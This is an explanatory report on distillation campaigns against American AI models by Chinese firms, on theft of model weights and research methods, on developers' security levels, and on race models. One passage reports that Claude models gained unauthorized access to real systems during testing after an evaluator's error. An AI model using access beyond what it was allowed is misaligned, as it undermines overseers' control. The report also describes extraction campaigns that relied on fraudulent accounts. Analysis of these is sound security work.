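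Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Toner, who heads a technology and security research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. It differs slightly in that the student matches the probabilities the teacher gave to all possible outputs, including those it did not choose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that an outsider cannot do this through an API, which does not reveal the necessary information. The Chinese companies are accused of the simpler practice of training on text that another company's model wrote.

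Distillation is common and often legitimate. Google makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distill commercial models for research. Developers object when a competitor distills their models to build a rival product.

### What a student model gains

Distillation works well for a narrow skill. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites substantial gains in mathematical reasoning and in writing code, and points out that a rival can focus all its questions on one valuable ability. Distillation also helps a developer enter a field where it has little data of its own. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A rival could collect a frontier model's answers to similar problems and use them as initial training data for its own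 model.

Some of what a student model acquires resembles tacit knowledge. A model's answers show its skill in use, and a student trained on millions of them can pick up habits that neither developer could describe. But the answers do not contain the engineers' know-how, such as how they chose the training data and ordered the stages of training, so a rival still has to develop that itself or get it some other way.

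Distillation also supplies only part of the training a model needs. Developers first train a model on trillions of words of general text and then on worked examples. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Distilled answers serve mainly as worked examples. Reinforcement learning needs the student model's own attempts, and generating these takes most of the computing at that stage. Lambert, who also wrote the Interconnects article, thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

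Even the worked examples are harder to use than they sound. Answers from a strong model sometimes make a student model worse, and a smaller model is often a better teacher than the most capable one. Modern models also reason in text before answering, and American developers often hide this reasoning from customers. Lambert says the answers are very hard to train on without it.

Toner told the Senate that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the work but not "steal" a model wholesale. A rival would need the weights to do that.

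### The accusations of 2026

American suspicions became public in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival OpenAI's and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

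In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs for distillation" and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, which quotes the memo, adds that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also accused DeepSeek in the memo of trying to "free-ride" on American work.

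Eleven days later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

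| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Date of accusation | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Multi-step tasks, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 | Software engineering, multi-step tasks |

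These attributions rest largely on records that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the firms it accused and used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their own services, so Anthropic probably did not mistake ordinary use for copying.

The US government took up the accusation in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, and Newsday reported that the administration would help American companies identify them. Defense One (2026) noted that the memorandum named no companies. It came a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. The Chinese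 embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

According to Anthropic, the largest campaign began the day before the White House's warning and continued for six weeks after it. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, the company said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total exceeds those of the other three companies combined. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Alibaba did not immediately respond.

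On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said performed at a world-class level. Six days later Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had developed it by distilling Fable, then Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). But OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

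China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusations lacked any evidence and were a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too closely for distillation to explain them. It did not address the accounts and exchanges Anthropic counted.

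The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory accuses Moonshot alone of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

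In the advisory, the agencies also dispute the low cost that had made DeepSeek famous, arguing that the figure left out the cost of distilled data. That omission makes the figure incomplete, but the agencies' objection does not establish by how much. They wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

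### How much the Chinese companies gained

Anthropic's counts give a rough idea of how much training material the companies collected. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, though enough for an experiment. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The developers of Olmo 3, an open American model, used 20 billion tokens for comparable training. On the same assumption, Alibaba would have collected about 290 to 720 billion.

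Answers on this scale are fairly cheap. Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens for Fable's output in July, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At that price, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $7.5 million to $20 million, and older Claude models cost less. Toner estimates that training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so buying the answers would save money if they replaced even a modest part of that work.

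But the number of answers collected is a poor measure of how much a student model gained from them. The advisory infers from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is central to the companies' work, though a company might collect answers in bulk just because they are cheap. *The Case for Imposing Costs*, which advocates sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign improved a model.

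Some experts agree with the advisory. Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee that DeepSeek used a distillation attack to create R1, citing a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve the model. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, making the more limited claim that theft through distillation is part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

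Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind American ones. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees and does not expect losing it to hurt them much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for large ones with plenty of their own data.

The Chinese companies' published research supports this view. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to the House committee, describes a DeepSeek method that reduces the computing and memory a model needs, which Z.AI has adopted. Moonshot developed another method for handling very long texts. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that changes to K3's design and training made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's.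 The companies could not have copied such designs from Claude's answers, which reveal little about how a model works inside.

This is good evidence that the companies can do original research, but it does not show how much they depend on American models. A developer can design an efficient model and then train it on a competitor's answers. Moonshot disclosed much about K3's design but not its training data, where any distillation would appear.

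K3 is the best-documented case. Users posted screenshots of the model identifying itself as Claude. Lambert says Chinese models do this because they learn clusters of words that recur in Claude's output. The screenshots are weak evidence by themselves, since Claude's answers also circulate on the web. According to AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and concluded that Moonshot had trained it on data from an older Claude model, not from Fable 5. His conclusion supports the general accusation but not Kratsios's specific one.

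Researchers also doubted Kratsios's claim because Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July, about two weeks before K3's release, as Shopifreaks (2026) reported. However, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disabled access to its Fable and Mythos models in June, so some people had been using Fable earlier, which weakens this argument. Lambert still thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. The September advisory repeated the accusation, perhaps based on account records that outside researchers have not seen. Moonshot may well have collected Fable's answers too late to use them in K3, in which case they would help its next model instead.

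The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how far the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. On cybersecurity tasks, the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to institute results quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). In 2026 the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, though they lagged further on long tasks. The commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and guesses that it is about six months behind overall.

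The gap narrowed during the largest campaigns. Distillation may have helped, but improvements in Chinese research could also have narrowed it. The institute's test measures how far behind the models are and can't distinguish between these causes. To do that, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the American answers, and only the companies have their training data.

On the available evidence, "core" is probably too strong a word. Distillation plausibly saved the companies months in coding and multi-step tasks, which most of the campaigns targeted. It cannot explain the design of their models or their reinforcement learning. Like the Soviet physicists who read American reports, the Chinese developers had to be able to do much of the work themselves before they could use the leader's results.

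American developers also learn from Chinese models. According to Fortune, Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent. The Commerce Ministry was right that this happens in both directions. But Moonshot offers its models for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude and does not sell it in China.

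### Breach of contract or espionage

American officials describe the Chinese companies' actions as theft. Kratsios wrote that small, efficient models made by legitimate distillation are vital to innovation, but that covert distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology" is unacceptable. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called it industrial espionage. Toner described it more narrowly, telling the Senate that the American companies judged it a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract violation. The advisory also said the Chinese companies had broken the American companies' "terms of use", as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

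Klaus Fuchs committed a crime by passing on information that the British and American governments kept secret. A distiller receives answers that the developer sells to the public, but breaks the developer's condition that customers not use them to build a competing model. According to Interconnects, many academics and small developers worried for years that they might be breaking the same condition, but American companies took no action against them.

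The people running the 2026 campaigns did more than ignore a condition of sale. They hid who they were and used some prompts to try to extract reasoning that the developers conceal. Toner thinks recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's outputs are trade secrets, and suggests that the law against unauthorized computer access may fit better because the companies used fraudulent credentials. Either law would be hard to enforce against people in China.

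As of June 2026, export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorized distillation either, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, which would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorize sanctions against them.

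Critics find the complaint hypocritical because American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and face lawsuits from authors and publishers over it. This weakens the developers' moral case but doesn't affect how much a rival gains. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government ordered the campaigns, whereas Moscow ordered its officers to find out about uranium. The known facts fit commercial fraud better than state espionage, although the attempts to obtain hidden reasoning come close to stealing secrets.

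### Why selling access exposes a model

The Manhattan Project had no customers, so it never had to let outsiders use its work. A commercial AI developer has to let strangers question its model millions of times a day, because their payments help fund the next one. It also cannot easily tell which users are competitors. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that a question sent for distillation looks just like a legitimate one. Anthropic says it can recognize a distillation campaign only from a pattern of many coordinated accounts sending huge numbers of similar prompts about the same narrow skill.

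Every defense has drawbacks for ordinary customers. Stricter account checks make a product harder to buy, and software that blocks suspicious use also blocks some legitimate work. Developers can hide a model's reasoning, as Google did with Gemini, but that takes it away from researchers who had been building on it. The September advisory suggests subtly altering answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

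A developer could also offer its best model only within its own products, or keep it for internal use. According to Interconnects, no leading company is likely to risk giving up its API, and restricting chip sales would slow Chinese developers far more than trying to stop distillation. Leading companies do keep some models internal and use them to generate training data. Rivals can't query these models, which limits what they can learn, although a model trained on another's output can occasionally surpass it. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had trained it on the output of unfinished versions of Opus.

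The most drastic defense against distillation is to cut off access to a model. This happened briefly in June 2026 for a different reason. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide, so its paying customers lost access along with any distillers. By July it was selling Fable to the public.

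## Theft of AI model weights and research secrets

A rival that steals the weights of a leader's model gets the model itself, rather than the imitation it would get by training its own model on the leader's answers. As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's private weights. In the best-documented theft from an AI developer, a Google engineer took designs for computing hardware, and a judge found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government.

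### What a rival gains from each source

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research organization RAND, compares the theft of model weights with the theft of "algorithmic insights", its term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A thief who has the weights can run the model immediately, or adapt it with further training, without doing any research. A thief who has a method must train a model to benefit from it, but the method can improve every model the thief trains from then on.

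One example of a technique worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. A rival that stole it before its inventors published it could have made each of its later language models much more useful, though the theft would not have given it a new model to run.

| Source | What the rival gets | What it still has to supply |
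|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A finished model and some clues to how its developer built it | Computers to run it, and research for a successor |
| Stolen code and training methods | Ways to train better or cheaper models | Compute, data and engineers |
| Hired staff | Tacit knowledge and a sense of what to try next | Compute, data and the rest of a team |
| Published papers | The main ideas, at the same time as everyone else | Details the papers leave out, compute, data and engineers |
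| Openly released weights | A finished model, usually weaker than the best private ones | Computers to run it, and research to improve it |

The Soviet Union had a stolen bomb design by the end of 1945 but did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until 1949. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only computers to run them. But the Nagasaki design was still worth copying after four years, while a four-year-old AI model is far behind the frontier. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or learn to build a successor.

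Stolen weights are also less useful to a rival that already has a good model. Anyone can download openly released weights, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that such models typically performed between the company's mid-sized Sonnet and its much stronger Mythos-class models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. A thief therefore gains only the difference between the best open model and the stolen one. The UK AI Security Institute measured a recent gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

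In a 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret and handed only to the People's Liberation Army". That is a reasonable point about a state that can train its own models, but open release matters more for countries and groups that could neither build a strong model nor steal one. They resemble Khan's customers, except that they can get the technology without paying for it or having it smuggled to them.

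Methods can be worth as much as weights because they partly replace compute. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Methods are also harder to guard, because a company can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and its employees' memories. Some of the most valuable methods can be explained briefly. Experts at a RAND workshop said an idea like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or party conversation.

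A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief who lacks them could sell it. How long it stays useful depends on how soon others discover the same method, which may take weeks or years. Stealing a method therefore saves a rival at most the time it would have needed to discover it or read about it.

Rivals learn many methods without theft. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI spreads too fast for any country to expect a durable lead, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figures don't show how much of this change came from theft, published research or the Chinese developers' own work.

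Hiring is usually legal too. An engineer who changes jobs may use general skills but may not take the former employer's files. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars and later became an Uber executive, broke this rule. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade secret theft and received an 18-month sentence in 2020, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The rule is hard to enforce because a company can search a departing engineer's laptop but can't check what the engineer remembers.

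### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

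Ding took plans for the machinery that trains models rather than the models. The files described Google's custom AI chips, the cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The nearest equivalent in a bomb program would be plans for an enrichment plant, like those Russell McNutt worked on for the Manhattan Project. A rival with Ding's files would still need a factory able to make the chips.

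In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

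On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026)). Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships linked to it, accusing them of taking part in or supporting the theft (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)).

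No public evidence so far shows that anyone built a computer from Ding's files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer telling the jury that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". The lawyer had an interest in saying this, but Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

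Khan had also started without a government behind him, but Pakistan soon gave him a laboratory. Ding applied to a Shanghai talent program, promising to help China match international levels of computing power, but the trial produced no evidence that officials received his files. His theft appears to have saved China almost no time. This was probably due to luck as much as security, since he had been copying files for almost a year while still working for Google.

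### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

The lack of a public case is only modest evidence that no one has stolen a frontier model. The owner may not notice that a model has been copied, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to stay silent. A government that stole a model would also have reason to hide it. Fuchs spied for years before investigators identified him.

Officials sometimes speak as if such thefts were established. Vice President Vance said in Paris in 2025 that "some authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. Abiri quotes this remark, but Vance could have been referring to distillation, documents such as Ding's, or ordinary software as easily as to weights.

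Theft is much more common in simulations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. Theft of weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, and when one was clearly ahead, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI.

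These findings come from the three lead facilitators, who recalled almost 200 hours of play in answer to an independent interviewer's questions. They may remember dramatic sessions better than others. The game also exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its designers wrote the rules that determine how likely a theft is to succeed. Players caught stealing face no real prison, sanctions or war.

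The games are therefore better evidence about incentives than about the likelihood of a real theft, which they cannot establish. Many different groups, given a rival's goals and a way to steal, decided stealing was worth trying. American forecasters in the 1940s failed to make the simple inference that the Soviet Union would decide the same.

### Security levels and what developers have achieved

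The current framework for judging a developer's security comes from a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on protecting model weights. They identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive helped write the study. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker than the last. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework from weights to methods, listing 44 kinds of attack.

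| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures to protect methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Screening new staff, formally separating secrets |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated networks, limits on foreign travel |
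| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The fifth level would make an AI company look rather like wartime Los Alamos, which still had several spies. But the RAND study recommends strict barriers between groups of researchers, which Los Alamos lacked, so that no single insider can learn as much as Fuchs did.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already be taking many of the measures that the lower levels require. The higher levels could take years to reach and might need government help. The study does not rate individual companies. The twenty experts it consulted disagreed about how much security is worth having, although those who wanted the strictest measures accepted that they would be costly, and those who stressed the costs did not generally deny the need.

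Some practices fall short even of the second level, which requires companies to store weights only on servers. In *Security*, a talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were still sometimes on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become rarer.

In May 2025 Anthropic described a security standard intended to protect weights against criminal groups, corporate spies, most insiders and broad, untargeted state campaigns. That is close to RAND's third level. Under the company's policy at the time, the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, a group that would include a spy like Fuchs.

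A critic argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company fell short even of this standard. Anthropic runs its models in other companies' data centers, and the critic thinks corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their employers' business and reputation. Amazon and Google are unlikely to steal the weights, but the argument is more worrying if a foreign intelligence service could recruit their staff or break into their systems, because Anthropic's security then depends partly on theirs.

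In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an error in an outside evaluator's test environment that gave the models internet access. No one stole anything from Anthropic, but the incidents show that a contractor's mistake can remove a restriction the developer was relying on.

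### Computing power as the counterpart of uranium

If thieves can get into AI companies, a leader's main protection may be that rivals lack the computers to use what they steal. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

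By that estimate, Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. A training run that used all of Colossus 2 for three months would take about three and a half years at Horinger if both sites ran equally smoothly.

Stolen methods could close only part of such a gap. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, stealing methods *m* months ahead of its own would cut a rival's compute needs by a factor of 2^(*m*/8). A rival six to nine months behind, which is Chhabra's estimate for Chinese developers, would need about half as much compute after stealing the leader's best methods. To cancel out a 14-fold disadvantage, it would need methods about two and a half years ahead of its own. This calculation is rough because the halving rate comes from models before 2024 and Chhabra was comparing finished models rather than methods, but a rival that stole methods would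 probably still need far more chips.

Stolen weights avoid this obstacle because the thief needs compute only to run the model. A military or intelligence service might need only enough for a few users, while a developer using thousands of copies to help design the model's successor would need far more. A chip shortage therefore limits what a rival can do with stolen weights, and how soon it can build a better model, more than whether it can use them at all.

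Comparing two sites is also weak evidence of the two countries' total capacity. Chinese developers can divide work among several data centers, rent computers abroad or use smuggled chips. But advanced chips are harder to replace than uranium was, because a country has to learn to manufacture them rather than find more in the ground. In Intelligence Rising, disruptions to the chip supply slowed but did not stop AI development, and made the players' conflicts less stable.

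### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Secrets about a company's methods are also evidence of how fast it is progressing, which governments and the public have reasons to want to know. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

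Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. That is plausible, because a valuable method can take few words to describe. But the company also has a commercial interest in keeping competitors uninformed, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more without seeing the evidence. They have METR's conclusion and its statement that the redacted material was important, so they must rely largely on METR's judgment.

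Letting a few outsiders see the details and publish only their conclusions reveals less than a general account like the Smyth Report, but it also means more people know the secrets. If Anthropic's reason for the redactions is right, competitors' progress depends partly on what Anthropic reveals.

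## What a dependent rival does to the case for racing

A leader whose work speeds up its rivals can't treat their completion dates as fixed when it decides how fast to go. This matters more the more time the rivals gain. The table compares six projects that drew on a leader's work. In one of them, the British bomb, the scientists had learned it legitimately.

| Rival's project | What it took | What it still lacked | Time saved | Confidence |
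|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | A tested design and thousands of pages of other data | Uranium, plutonium and the industry to make them | One to two years | Medium |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1955 | Plans for a design that did not work | The two-stage idea | Little or none from the plans | Fairly high |
| British atomic bomb, 1952 | Its scientists' memories of Los Alamos | Plutonium, money and manufacturing skill | Unclear, probably not many years | Low |
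| Pakistani enrichment, from 1978 | Centrifuge drawings and a list of suppliers | Parts its industry could not make | Several years | Low to medium |
| Chinese AI models, 2025–2026 | Millions of answers from American models | Compute, and methods that answers do not reveal | Some months | Low |
| Linwei Ding's start-up, 2023 | Plans for Google's AI hardware | A factory able to make the chips | Almost none | Fairly high |

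Pakistan probably gained the most time from copying. Libya bought far more from Khan's network but could not use it, and the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without spies a year or two later. Copying may therefore help most when a rival can use the leader's work but is still far from matching it alone. This pattern is tentative because it rests on the few cases that were discovered.

These estimates assume that the leader's project still existed. A leader deciding whether to build at all needs to know how much longer the rival would take if that project never existed. That figure is larger and much less certain. For the Soviet bomb, it might be anywhere from five years to several decades.

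### A simple model of a dependent rival

The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it comes from no published study. Let L be the year in which the leader finishes, and N the year in which the rival would finish if the leader did not exist. Let d be the number of years the rival needs to catch up once the leader has succeeded and it can draw on the leader's work. The rival finishes at the earlier of two dates:

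R = min(N, L + d)

The leader's lead is R − L, which is the smaller of N − L and d.

Suppose the leader finishes in year 4 (L = 4) and the rival, by copying, finishes one year later (d = 1), in year 5. Alone, the rival would need until year 8 (N = 8). If the leader speeds up by a year, it finishes in year 3 and the rival in year 4. The lead is still one year, and both sides have had a year less to make the technology safe. An independent rival due in year 5 would still finish in year 5, so the same speedup would double the lead to two years.

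| Leader's choice | Leader finishes | Dependent rival finishes | Independent rival finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to its plan | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| Speed up by a year | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| Slow down by two years | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 5 |
| Spend an extra year on security, raising d to 2 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 5 |
| Stop | Never | Year 8 | Year 5 |

If the leader keeps to its plan, both kinds of rival finish in year 5, so the leader can't tell which kind it faces from the size of the rival's lag alone.

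The leader in this example can also slow down without losing any of its lead, as long as it finishes by year 7 (N − d). Between years 7 and 8, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. After year 8, the rival is first. The race argument therefore gives the leader no reason to hurry against a fully dependent rival, though it is still a reason not to stop permanently.

If the leader stops, the rival gets the technology in year 8 instead of year 5. This gives the world three more years to prepare, but the rival then has the technology alone. Whether that is better depends on how much worse the rival's monopoly would be than a world in which both have the technology, and the model does not estimate that difference.

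Few real rivals depend on the leader completely. Suppose that a share s of any speed-up by the leader passes to the rival. Each year of speed-up then adds 1 − s years to the lead, which is the whole year if the rival is independent (s = 0) and nothing if it is fully dependent (s = 1). With s = 0.75, a year of speed-up adds three months of lead and brings the rival's success forward by nine months. To gain a full year of lead, the leader would have to speed up by 1/(1 − s) years, or four years in this case. By the same arithmetic, the leader also loses less by slowing down, because a year's delay shortens the lead by only three months.

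In the Soviet case, s was probably well below one. If the United States had tested a bomb in July 1944, the Soviet Union would have had to start its crash program while still fighting Germany, ten months before it found the German uranium. It would have been very unlikely to test its copy a full year earlier than it did. The delay d therefore depends on what the rival has available when the leader succeeds.

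For AI, nobody has a good estimate of s. Chhabra estimated that distillation had cut the American lead from about 18 months to between six and nine, but that is an estimate of how much copying shortens the lead, not of how the rival's date would change if the leader worked faster. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that an earlier release would have given it better answers sooner, but nobody knows how much sooner its own next model would then have appeared.

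### Published models of races

Formal models of AI races are mostly about how competition affects safety. The main ones leave out leakage, in which one side's progress adds to the other's ability.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is set at random, independently of the others, so no work leaks between teams. A team's score rises with its ability and falls with the precautions it takes, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution, a number p between 0 and 1, is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

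If the teams know one another's abilities, the size of the leader's lead, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To win, the second team has to cut its precautions to just below p − Δ, which is also its chance of a good result. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect p(1 − e). The two are equal when p = Δ/e. If the leader took more precautions than that, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking the leader. With e = 1, a lead of 0.6 therefore means a 40% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 means a 70% risk.

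In this case, a theft that halved the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise the risk from 40% to 70%, even though the leader had lost none of its own ability. If the discovery of the theft also increased enmity, the risk would rise further.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information about how capable each team is increases the danger, but this is different from information about how to build AI. With two teams, maximum enmity and abilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 50% if neither team knows its own ability or the other's, and about 67% if both teams know both abilities.

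A close race can be less dangerous than a lopsided one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back until it catches up, so catching up makes the race more dangerous, as in the earlier model. If the states are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version to get ahead, and catching up lowers the shared risk.

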